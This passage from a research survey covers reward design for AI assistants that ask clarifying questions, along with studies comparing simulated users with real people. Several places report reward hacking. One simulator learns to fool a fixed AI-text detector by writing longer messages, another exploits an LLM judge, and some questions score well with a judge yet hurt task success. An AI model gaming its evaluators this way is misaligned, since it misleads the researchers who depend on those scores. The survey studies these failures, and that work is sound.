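Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, use the correct final answer *y\**. They take the probabilities from a reference model that stays fixed while the assistant trains:

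$$\mathrm{IG} = \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h,a,o) - \log P_{\text{ref}}(y^* \mid h,a)$$

If the user's answer raises the probability of *y\** from 0.2 to 0.6, the credit is log 3, or about 1.1. If the user just repeats the request and the probability stays at 0.2, the credit is zero.

Kong and colleagues need neither the goal nor the correct answer for this part of the reward. They look at the assistant's own next action *b*, again *L* tokens long, and ask how much less likely it would have been if the reply had read "No information found" (written ∅):

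$$r = \frac{1}{L}\big[\log \pi(b \mid h,a,o) - \log \pi(b \mid h,a,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here π is the assistant itself. This reward works for any task, but it favors a change of plan whether or not the new plan is better. An answer that sends the assistant to the wrong meeting can receive as much reward as one that sends it to the right meeting.

The information an answer provides also differs from the value of asking the question. In the two-meetings example at 70 to 30, a truthful answer provides 0.61 units of information on average, no matter how serious a mistake would be, but asking is more valuable when a mistake would be more serious. None of the three formulas accounts for the seriousness of a mistake or subtracts anything for the user's time.

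Deng and colleagues use their reward alone. They trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model to watch an agent working in a simulated shop or airline and ask the user questions when needed. To keep vague questions from earning credit, they trained it with a simulated user that gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions.

With the trained questioner, average success across five agents rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained 8-billion-parameter model in the same role asked 2.6 questions per task, and success was slightly lower than without questions, at 23.0%. The gain from the trained questioner was only 3.7 points, but the agents may have had little room to improve. One agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks without questions, 17.8% with the trained questioner, and only 18.0% when it had the user's full instructions from the start.

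For comparison, they also trained the questioner on an LLM judge's opinion of its questions. That version did equally well on the shop tasks, where it had trained, but on the airline tasks the agent succeeded only 8.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% with no questions. This suggests that questions that look good to a judge can do harm, though there were only 50 airline tasks, so the difference is about three tasks.

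In another comparison, they dropped the second term of the formula, and success fell from 17.8% to 12.8%. By the published method, this should make no difference, because the term is the same for every candidate question at a given point in a conversation and training uses only the differences between candidates. The five-point drop probably came from chance, which can have a large effect in such small tests, or from how the program scored the choice not to ask.

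Kong and colleagues combine information with task success. They add two advantages, each of which says how far a score lies above or below its group's average:

$$A = A_{\text{task}} + \beta\, g(\sigma)\, A_{\text{info}}, \qquad g(\sigma) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\sigma/T}}$$

Here σ is the spread of task scores within the group, while β and *T* are constants. If all attempts scored the same, *g* is one half, and the assistant learns only from the information bonus. As the scores spread out, *g* falls towards zero, and the assistant learns mainly from task success. The bonus therefore fades as the assistant starts to succeed at some attempts, which is roughly what the beginner in the earlier example needs.

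| Average score, simulated user | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Task and information, fixed weights | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Task and information, fading weight | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The smaller model did slightly worse after training that rewarded only information than before any training. Kong and colleagues prove that an assistant can't reliably identify what the user wants without gathering a minimum amount of information, but that isn't enough, because the assistant still has to do the task. Qian and colleagues' method, which gives no extra reward for information, reached 0.395 and 0.416 in the same tests. Most of the advantage over their method therefore depends on letting the reward for information fade.

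Fading also improved the questions. With fixed weights, generic questions like "Can you tell me more?" became much more frequent and conversations grew longer. An assistant could try to collect information credit with such questions because they draw out long replies, but among the tenth of turns with the highest credit, 59% were targeted questions and 12% were generic.

### When to ask and what to ask

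The reward in CIGAsk, the system that Li, Wu and Meng built, has three parts: the F1 score of the final answer, 0.3 times the information credit IG for each question, and a bonus or penalty that depends on whether human annotators labelled the request ambiguous.

| | Assistant asks | Assistant doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear request | −0.3 | 0 |

This removes the main flaw of a flat bonus, because a question about a clear request now costs 0.3. The bonus still leans towards asking. If the assistant thinks a request has probability *p* of being labelled ambiguous, asking earns 0.3(2*p* − 1) on average and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Asking therefore pays when *p* is above one third. If silence on a clear request also earned +0.3, the threshold would be one half. (Training rescales the scores within each group of attempts, which blurs these thresholds.)

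Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial tables. GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to keep replies under 20 words, give only the detail requested and push back on vague questions. In one example, the user asked for "the operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that had figures for 2018 and 2019. The untrained model asked for more context, got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The trained model asked which period the user meant, was told "December 31, 2019" and gave the right figure.

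They then removed the information credit and the bonus, separately and together, and tested each version on the same 1,952 questions, again with GPT-4o simulating the user.

| Reward | F1, all requests | F1 after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, information and bonus | 79.5 | 76.8 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Answer and information | 73.6 | 73.3 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
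| Answer and bonus | 74.4 | 70.0 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Answer only | 68.3 | 65.7 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The bonus affects when the model asks. Without it, the model asked clarifying questions about only 17% of the ambiguous requests. Removing the information credit mainly changed what the model asked. It still asked often, but its answers after asking were worse by 6.8 points. The effect was much larger in a 3-billion-parameter model, where F1 after asking fell to nearly zero without the credit. In the last row, as in the earlier example, a model that earned points only for right answers hardly learned to ask.

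Removing the bonus also roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In most of these failures, the model either wrote a question and then a plausible answer to it instead of waiting for the user, or restated the request without asking anything, so the simulated user had nothing to respond to. The model without the bonus asked less often during training, so it may have had less practice at asking properly.

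Each version was trained only once, so differences of a few points between rows may be due to chance. The "after asking" column also compares different sets of requests, because each version chose when to ask. Overall F1 also depended on the size of the bonus, falling to about 70 when Li and colleagues changed it from 0.3 to either 0.1 or 0.5.

The full system also asks more than you would expect from its headline score. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. If the test requests have the same mix, the model asked for clarification on roughly 270 ambiguous requests and 430 clear ones, so about 60% of its questions were needless by the annotators' labels. The share of needless questions seems to depend on the starting model. Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained the same way, asked for clarification on 81% of the ambiguous requests and only 3% of the clear ones.

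Rewarding questions for the information they obtain depends on the simulated user giving accurate answers. When Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the simulated user, F1 was almost unchanged at 78.3. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it fell to 67.7, no better than when only the answer was rewarded. In eight ambiguous cases they checked by hand, the smaller simulator's reply matched the user's intended meaning only once. A good question earned no credit when the reply was wrong.

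The choice of model used to measure the information also matters. F1 fell to 60.7 when the assistant in training, rather than the fixed reference model, scored its questions. Because the assistant changes throughout training, it can give the same question different scores at different times. Deng and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both report gains despite using the changing assistant to score questions, so the problem may depend on the rest of the method.

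### A price on the user's effort

The bonus in CIGAsk needs labels that say which requests are ambiguous. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, instead price each question by the work it gives the user. Their environment, UserVille, takes precisely worded tasks, has a language model rewrite them vaguely, and gives the simulated user the precise version. The training method, PPP, adds three rewards:

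$$R = R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{effort}} + R_{\text{preferences}}$$

The simulated user rates each question by how much effort it takes to answer. A question is low-effort if the simulated user can answer it from the precise version of the task. A question it can't or won't answer counts as medium effort and lowers the reward by 0.1. A question that would require the user to read documentation or explore the code counts as high effort and lowers the reward by 0.5. If all the questions are low-effort, the reward rises by 0.05. Following the user's stated preferences also adds 0.05, and each violation lowers the reward. These preferences include asking everything in one turn, asking only multiple-choice questions and not asking at all.

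A high-effort question therefore raises the expected reward only if it raises the expected task score by more than 0.5. A fixed penalty per turn would subtract the same amount for "Which version are you using?" as for a request to trace a bug through the code. Sun and colleagues limited the total reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts so, oddly, an attempt that fails completely gets no lower reward for also burdening the user, and a complete success gets no higher reward from the small bonuses.

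They trained a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance on two tasks: finding the functions in a codebase that a bug fix must change, and researching hard questions in a collection of documents. GPT-5-Nano played the user in training and in the main tests. The effort score is the percentage of conversations that stayed low-effort. A conversation also fails if the assistant gives a wrong solution to a vague request without asking anything. The preference score counts only conversations where the assistant asked a question.

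| | Code: task | Code: effort | Code: preferences | Research: task | Research: effort | Research: preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 36.6 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 43.2 | 71.4 |
| Before training | 38.6 | 43.7 | 69.1 | 18.2 | 37.6 | 64.8 |
| Task reward only | 56.8 | 42.5 | 57.4 | 25.5 | 39.6 | 48.2 |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8 | 94.2 | 23.0 | 44.8 | 77.2 |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2 | 47.3 | 26.6 | 47.4 | 55.5 |
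| All three (PPP) | 56.3 | 75.6 | 89.3 | 26.6 | 47.7 | 76.9 |

The average of the six scores rose from 45.3 to 62.0 with PPP, compared with 40.4 for GPT-5. But training with the task reward alone did about as well on the tasks. The other two rewards changed how the model interacted with the user. With the task reward alone, the model became worse at following preferences than it was before training, and it barely improved at keeping effort low. There was also a slight trade-off between the two additional rewards. On the code task, the effort and preference scores were each highest when the other's reward was left out.

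As with the interactivity scores in CollabLLM, the largest gains are on measures that training rewarded directly, and here the simulated user itself rates the effort. The scores held up when other OpenAI models played the user, which makes it less likely that the model had learned only how GPT-5-Nano behaves. The eight preferences that Sun and colleagues kept out of training improved too. Most of those are rules about form, such as writing exactly three sentences or including a joke. They are easy to check, but following them is weak evidence that the model adapts to a person.

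With the effort penalty, the average number of questions per conversation rose from about 0.5 to 1.2 during training on the code task, and almost all of the increase came from questions that took the user little effort to answer. Without the penalty, the model asked more and more questions that the user couldn't answer or had to research. The trained model always asked something when a request was vague, but rarely did when it was precise.

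The habit carried over to the harder task of fixing the bug instead of just locating it. On 100 vague requests, the model's success rate rose from 29% to about 36%. On precise requests it fell from 56% to 53%, so the training may have slightly weakened the model on tasks where it had no need to ask. Sun and colleagues didn't test the model with people, which they list as a limitation.

### Missing details that matter and that the user knows

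Rewarding the finished task takes a lot of computation when the task is long. To score one set of questions about a software bug, a coding agent would have to work through up to 30 steps and then run the project's tests. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) therefore measured in advance which missing details matter most and rewarded questions about those. They trained CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that asks all its questions before a separate coding agent starts work.

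Researchers sorted the details that bug reports leave out into six categories, such as error messages, expected behaviour and software versions. They then removed different combinations of these details from real reports and had an AI agent attempt 700 of the shortened versions without asking questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues divided up the effect using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing the result of teamwork among the members. They applied it to a statistical model that predicted the agent's success from the categories of information present in each report. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor the version number, 40% with only the message, 25% with only the version, and 50% with both. The message adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second,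 so its share is the average, 22.5. The version adds 5 or 10, so its share is 7.5, and the two shares add up to the full 30-point gain.

Error information had the most weight, at 34% of the total, followed by implementation details (18%), versions and environment (16%), steps to reproduce the bug (14%), expected behaviour (11%) and external references (7%). The confidence intervals overlap, so the researchers call the order a trend, not a firm ranking. They also argue that the details people omit most often are not the ones that matter most, but their figures conflict. In the text, expected behaviour is missing from 65% of vague reports and error information from 33%, whereas the table reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, the most valuable category.

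A clarifying question should ask for information that matters and that the user can supply. Someone who reports a bug can paste an error message but probably can't describe the internal state of a cache. Vijayvargiya and colleagues count a question as answerable if the full report contains the answer and the shortened one doesn't. They found that answerable questions tend to ask for things the user can see or do, such as sharing an error trace or running a command. When models asked more questions about a report, a smaller share of the questions were answerable, and the agent's success levelled off.

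The reward for a set of questions is the average of four scores, each between 0 and 1:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\,(r_{\text{new}} + r_{\text{varied}} + r_{\text{answerable}} + r_{\text{relevant}})$$

The first three are the share of questions that ask for something not already in the report, the share that aren't generic or repetitive, and the share that the user can answer. The last is the average Shapley weight of the categories the questions ask about. A set of questions that scores below 0.5 on either of the first two gets no reward. Otherwise the model could earn points for answerable questions by asking about things the user had already written.

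On 250 shortened reports, with GPT-5 playing the user, the results were as follows.

| | Solved | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | none |
| GPT-5 asks | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI asks | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Agent has the full report | 41.6% | none |

CLARITI roughly matched GPT-5, solving three more of the 250 reports, and asked 41% fewer questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues say that it recovered 88% of the performance possible with full reports, but the agent solved over a fifth of the shortened reports without any help. From that baseline, CLARITI closed 75% of the gap to full reports, and GPT-5 closed 69%. About 26% of CLARITI's questions were requests for error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. On one report, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and CLARITI asked none.

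Removing relevance from the reward lowered success to 32.0%, and removing answerability lowered it to 24.4%, barely higher than when the agent asked nothing. Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering what the agent has to read, but this explanation fits their results poorly. Without the answerability reward, the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%. GPT-5 Nano's questions were unanswerable just as often, yet the agent solved 29.6% of the reports with them. Something else must account for much of the drop, perhaps a difference between the questions that neither score captures.

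Even after training, nearly two thirds of CLARITI's questions were not answerable by this measure. Real users might be able to answer more of them, or fewer. The person who filed the report can look at the screen again or rerun the program to find something the report never mentioned, but they may also have forgotten what they did or not understand the question.

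## How closely do simulated users resemble real people?

An assistant trained with a simulated user learns which questions that user answers well. Most researchers use a prompted simulator, an ordinary language model told to role-play a person. They can check a simulator directly by giving real people the same tasks and the same assistant, then comparing the conversations.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for an airline and an online shop. Each task describes what a customer wants, and an automatic check compares the company's final database with the expected result. The researchers recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in a chat with an assistant built on GPT-5.2. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks. Then 31 simulators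 played the same customers with the same assistant.

### The User-Sim Index

To summarise how closely a simulator matches people, Zhou and colleagues average six scores, each out of 100:

$$\text{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\big[D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\text{ECE}) + 100(1-\text{MAE})\big]$$

The four *D* scores compare behaviour: writing style, how much information the user gives and how early, how the user asks questions and expresses doubt, and reactions such as frustration or a change of approach. A program counts words and patterns in the messages. If a behaviour has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is

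$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}$$

For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 7. Polite words appeared in 15.3% of people's messages and 49% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48. Each *D* is the average of several such scores.

ECE is the gap between the assistant's success rate with the simulator and its success rate with people, averaged across five levels of task difficulty. MAE is the average gap between the simulator's and the participants' ratings of the same conversations.

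When the researchers compared the three groups of participants with each other, the index was 92.7. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Giving information | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Questions and doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reactions | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task results | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 |

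Writing style accounts for about two fifths of the gap between the two totals, but it includes politeness and the use of dashes, which probably matter little to an assistant learning what to ask. On task results, the simulator came almost as close to people as the groups of people came to each other. A simulator's total is therefore weak evidence of whether it is suitable for training, and Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

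More capable models were not reliably better at playing users, except to some extent within OpenAI's GPT series. Even in that series, GPT-4o-mini scored 72.1, about the same as the much stronger GPT-5 at 72.4. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to play the user when they trained CollabLLM.

### An easier customer

The assistant completed 63.6% of the tasks when people played the customer. It completed more with most of the prompted simulators, up to 77.8%. Changing the customer therefore raised the completion rate by up to 14 points, which would be a good gain for a new training method.

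In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant gave a name and postcode when asked, gave a username when the lookup failed, and wrote "I am not sure" when the assistant asked which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, simulating the same customer, finished in three turns. It wrote in full sentences, confirmed the order number once the assistant had found it, and asked for the refund through PayPal.

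GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice as often as the participants, even when its instructions left nothing in doubt. It also proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people. If a lookup failed, it might politely offer an email address, whereas a participant was more likely to repeat the request or complain. These percentages come from matching words in all the messages, including those that didn't follow a mistake, so they are only a rough guide to how users react to errors.

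The human participants were an imperfect comparison too, because they were playing a part and had no refund of their own at stake. The researchers also kept only the conversations that GPT-5 rated as adequate role-play, which may have removed some careless or unusual customers.

After each chat, participants rated the assistant, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's ratings of whether the assistant felt human-like ("no", "partially" or "yes") were on average more than a full step higher than participants'. Its ratings of whether they would use the assistant again were 0.83 higher on a five-step scale. The paper's abstract calls simulated feedback "uniformly more positive", but GPT-5.1 gave slightly lower ratings than people did for whether the assistant had completed the task. It rated the experience more highly, perhaps because it only read the conversations, while participants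 had to take part in them. Such inflated ratings are a problem for rewards like Sun and colleagues', in which the simulated user rates the effort of answering, and they might also reward flattery.

The participants often disagreed with the automatic check too. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed it to be successes, and 33% of those that passed it to be failures or only partial successes. Zhou and colleagues blame the check, and an earlier audit did find faults in the benchmark. But a customer can also leave satisfied without noticing that the assistant changed the wrong record. Since the same check scored people and simulators, the difference in their success rates is still some evidence of how they differ as customers.

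### Why a good assistant plays a poor user

Companies train assistants to write complete, polite and well-organised replies, and a model trained this way still writes like that when it plays a user. A person asking for help saves effort by typing a few words and letting the assistant ask for the rest, but a model has no such reason to be brief. It has also learned to help whoever it is talking to, so when it plays a user it helps the assistant finish the task.

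A comparison of two versions of one small model supports this explanation. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested simulated conversations with three programs that detect machine-written text. When they instructed Llama-3.1-8B to play a user, only 2.6% of its conversations passed as human-written on at least one detector. After they trained the same model on messages from real users, 68.2% did. GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, reached only 10.2% with instructions alone. The original Llama model was therefore capable of writing much more like a user, but its training as an assistant had taught it to write differently.

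Better instructions don't easily fix this. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and push back after mistakes. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from people's 6%, and the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They tested only one such prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt may exist.

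### Training on real users' messages

A fine-tuned simulator learns from real conversations to predict the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Naous and colleagues trained one such simulator, UserLM-8B, on WildChat, a large collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

This makes a simulator sound more human but follow a script less reliably. On Zhou and colleagues' tasks, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index. Its messages contained nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes as people's did, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with each of the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' trouble with complex instructions, not to more realistic behaviour.

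Gul and colleagues tried to fix the weakness with UserLM-2.0. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B on users' messages from WildChat, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$R = r_{\text{quality}}\,(r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{natural}} + r_{\text{end}})$$

The quality score is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats an earlier message word for word or starts talking like the assistant, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the goal's details that the simulator mentions. The last term rewards the simulator for ending the conversation once it has mentioned all the details and penalises it for stopping too soon.

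The naturalness score is 1 if a detector mistakes the simulated conversation for one with a real person, and 0 if not. When the detector stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing longer messages over fewer turns. Gul and colleagues therefore retrained the detector every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations.

They call a simulated conversation valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the goal, and at least one of three detectors classifies it as real. They trained the strictest detector in the table separately to recognise each simulator, and its score is the average probability it gave that a conversation was real.

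| | Goal covered | Fooled a detector | Strictest detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 79.7% | 10.2% | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8B | 64.2% | 50.2% | 12.7% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 68.2% | 25.3% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 9.4% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 96.4% | 80.2% |

UserLM-2.0 scored 46.2%, over three times the best earlier simulator's 14.1%. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from staying on task and ending conversations properly. The effect on naturalness depends on the detector, although Gul and colleagues say that naturalness did not suffer. Scores fell from 25.3% to 9.4% on the strictest detector and from 50.7% to 36.1% on a more general one. The conversations scored as more human than before only on Pangram, a commercial detector.

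The remaining gap is largest for complicated requests. When the goal had seven details to convey, 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid, compared with 82% of the real ones. The comparison slightly favours real users, because the researchers extracted the goals from those users' own conversations. UserLM-2.0 was trained only on ordinary chats, so it may be worse at simulating people who use an assistant to change bookings or edit files.

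Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, turned the Turing test into a reward. An LLM judge sees a person's earlier messages and two possible next messages, one from that person and one from the simulator. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the person's message seems much more likely to be the real one, to 7, if the simulator's does. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\min(s,5)-1}{6}$$

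The cap at 5 means that the simulator gains nothing when the judge rates it as much more human than the real person. In early experiments, such ratings were a sign that the simulator was exploiting the judge.

When 360 people took the same test, they picked the simulator's message over the real one 57% of the time in chats with assistants and 50% of the time, the same as chance, in Reddit discussions. These results don't show that the messages were indistinguishable, because a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was usually at least as good as the human judges at spotting the real one. The test also covers only one message at a time, so a simulator could pass it and still reveal everything too early or lose track of its goal. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their simulator could pursue a goal.

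### What changes when the assistant asks

How much a simulated user volunteers matters more for training an assistant to ask clarifying questions than whether the simulated user sounds human. In Gul and colleagues' data, real users' first messages contained 56% of the details they eventually needed to convey, while those from language models prompted to simulate users contained 70 to 77%. The assistant therefore has less to ask about, so a question appears less valuable in simulation than it would be with real people.

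In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often the simulator had broken its own rules in conversations where the assistant succeeded. They used a corrected later version of the τ-bench tasks and a judge that looked for twelve kinds of error. With five earlier simulator designs, 48.1 to 60.6% of the successful conversations contained at least one simulator error. In many of these conversations, the simulator had revealed key information too early or given in when the assistant struggled. But some errors, such as leaving before the task is finished, work against the assistant, so the figures don't mean that half of the successes were undeserved.

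Many of these errors are memory failures. A prompted simulator has to work out from the conversation so far which of the user's goals have been met and which remain, and it may lose track in a long conversation. Zheng and colleagues' own design, ARGUS, keeps the remaining goals in a separate list, which the model updates before each message and uses to write it. For instance, if the assistant asks for a postcode, the model puts that request at the top of the list, answers it, removes it and returns to the refund. With ARGUS, the share of successes that contained an error fell to 33.6%.

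The judge was the same language model that played the assistant. It scored how well the simulator followed instructions and did not compare it with real people, who also forget things and change their minds. A simulator that always follows its instructions could be less realistic than one that sometimes breaks them.

A simulated user may also know too much. The one in CollabLLM, for example, had the finished essay. Zhou and colleagues' study and other comparisons of this kind don't show how often real users can't answer a question, because their participants had the task on screen or had chosen the goal themselves. The clearest sign that simulators know too much is how they react to mistakes.

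*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared simulated users' replies with real ones in WildChat conversations where the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. An LLM judge labelled whether each reply disputed what the assistant had said. When real users replied, they disputed what it said after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, GPT-6 Luna, did so after 27.1% of each.

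Luna was responding mainly to whether the assistant was right. The table gives the share of replies that disputed the assistant's message.

| | Real users | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, assistant right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| Challenge, assistant wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Endorsement, assistant right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| Endorsement, assistant wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

When the user made a false claim and the assistant agreed with it, Luna often argued against the claim it was supposed to hold. In one conversation, the user argued that no one can ever see anything fall into a black hole, and the assistant agreed. The real user then restated the argument, while Luna, replying in the user's place, explained why the argument was wrong.

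This could distort how an assistant learns to weigh asking against guessing. In the two-meetings example, a guess is right 70% of the time, and a correction brings a wrong guess back up to a value of 0.9. If the user catches half of the wrong guesses, guessing is worth about 0.83 and asking adds about 0.17. If the user catches only a quarter, asking adds about 0.23. A simulated user who catches more mistakes than people do therefore makes guessing look safer than it is. (Huang studied disputes about facts and opinions, not wrong guesses about what the user meant, so the size of the effect is unknown.)

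Three other models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, disputed challenges more often than endorsements, as people do, but disputed both far more often than people did. Claude Haiku 4.5 disputed both a little less often than people did. So four of the five simulators were more argumentative than real users, whereas Zhou and colleagues found simulators too accommodating. The two studies used different models and measures, and a customer who wants a refund may behave differently from someone defending an opinion. No human checked the labels in Huang's study. When a second language model judged which challenges were correct, real users also disputed wrong ones about twice as often as right ones. These findings don't show that simulated users in general accept wrong answers, or that they reliably catch them.

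Simulators also seem very patient. Huang let them end the conversation instead of replying, but they rarely did. In one sample, Luna stopped only 3.5% of the time. Real users left more often after a challenge than after an endorsement. Zhou and colleagues' participants had agreed to finish the task, so their study can't show when a customer would give up. Neither study measured how many clarifying questions people will answer before they leave, which an assistant would need to learn.

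### Where simulated users come close

For some purposes, a simulated user doesn't have to behave exactly like a person. In Dai, He and colleagues' *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026), an assistant has to work out which of 15 similar products a shopper wants. The simulator starts with a loose idea of the product and updates it after each exchange, so it reveals the details gradually. To check the simulator, the researchers asked 75 people to choose something they had bought on Amazon and describe it to one of three assistants. They then built simulated users who wanted the same products.

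On average, the assistants identified the right product 40.9% of the time with people and 42.0% with simulated users, in conversations of similar length (13.2 and 12.5 turns). The gradual disclosure seems to matter, because without it all three assistants scored higher and finished sooner. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulated user had become too transparent.

Although the averages are close, individual assistants performed differently with people and simulated users. GPT-5.4 found the right product 50.0% of the time with people but only 36.5% with simulated users. The averages imply that Qwen3.5-9B found it about 29% of the time with people and 42% with simulated users. GPT-5.4 was thus the best of the three assistants with people and the worst in simulation. With only 25 people per assistant, this reversal could easily be due to chance. Even so, the study can't establish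 that simulated users rank assistants correctly, which someone choosing between two training methods needs to know.

There is better evidence that this simulator responds to good questions. Dai and colleagues had 50 people take the assistant's place and question the simulated user about one of five products, then asked 14 language models to pick the product from the transcripts. The typical model was right 49.5% of the time, compared with about 25% after questioning the user itself. The simulated user gave more of the necessary information to people, who asked better questions. Practicing on such a user could therefore teach an assistant something about what to ask, even if the user's manner is unrealistic.

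Zhou and colleagues also consider simulators useful for quick, repeatable experiments and broad comparisons. They suggest testing assistants widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. This approach works best when the user has a definite goal that researchers can write down. Dai and colleagues' shoppers had already bought the product they described, so the agreement between people and simulators may not hold for someone who wants a good laptop but hasn't decided what "good" means.

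## Do the gains carry over to real people?

A simulated user can differ from a person in many ways and still teach an assistant something useful. To find out whether it has, researchers need to have people use both the trained assistant and the same model without the training, then compare the results and how much effort people put in to get them. A small trial by Qian and colleagues shows that testing only the trained assistant isn't enough.

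Five PhD students in computer science, all unpaid volunteers, took over GPT-4o's role as the user in two guessing games. In one game, the assistant asks questions to work out what the user is thinking of. The 4-billion-parameter model guessed right in 78% of rounds with the students and 61% with GPT-4o. The 8-billion-parameter model guessed right in 78% with the students and 56% with GPT-4o. In the other game, the assistant has to work out the hidden twist in a strange story. The smaller model scored 0.30 with the students and 0.18 with GPT-4o.

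But the students made the games easier. GPT-4o usually answered with one word, such as "Yes", "No" or "Maybe", while the students sometimes added hints, such as that an event happened in the past, "but not that far". Qian and colleagues take this as a sign that people treat assistants as collaborators, and they call the test preliminary. The hints would presumably have helped an untrained model too, but the students didn't play with one, so the trial can't show whether training helped. The human customers in Zhou and colleagues' study were harder to work with than simulators, but this trial shows that people aren't always harder.

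### Writing documents with CollabLLM

Wu and colleagues compared trained and untrained assistants in a study with 201 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each worker received a random document type (a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement) and chose a topic from a list, such as a detective story set in a neon-lit future. The workers then answered at least six preparatory questions, such as who the detective was. So they began with a rough plan, whereas the simulated user in training had a finished article.

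Next, they wrote the document in a chat with one of the three assistants from the simulated tests (untrained, prompted to ask, or trained), without knowing which. Everyone had to complete at least eight exchanges. They rated the conversation from 1 to 10 after every three exchanges, and rated the document and the whole interaction at the end.

| Share of participants | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
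| Rated their document "good" (8–9) | 88.5% | 91.4% |
| Rated their document "very good" (9–10) | 39.3% | 56.9% |
| Found the assistant highly engaging | 42.6% | 63.8% |

The shares for "good" and "very good" add up to more than 100%, so "good" presumably includes everyone who gave at least 8. Most people were happy with their document whichever assistant they had, and the assistants differed mainly in how many people gave the document a top score.

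The abstract reports that the trained model raised user satisfaction by 17.6%. This is exactly the difference between 56.9% and 39.3%, so it probably means that the share of people giving their document a top score rose by 17.6 percentage points. It can't be the increase in the average score, which was at most about 12%. The trained model's documents averaged 8.50, and the shares in the table imply that the untrained model's averaged at least 7.6.

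The percentages are consistent with groups of 58 and 61 people, which would mean that 33 people in one group and 24 in the other gave top scores. With groups that small, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about zero to 35 percentage points. The result for engagement is slightly more certain, with an interval from about 4 to 39 points. It also points in the same direction as the LLM judge's interactivity scores in the simulated tests.

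Participants finished 10.4% sooner with the trained model than with the untrained one, and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted one. Conversations averaged 28 minutes including breaks, so participants saved roughly three and five minutes respectively. Their ratings of the trained and prompted models rose as the conversation went on, and the trained model's ratings were higher on average at every stage. Ratings of the untrained model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges.

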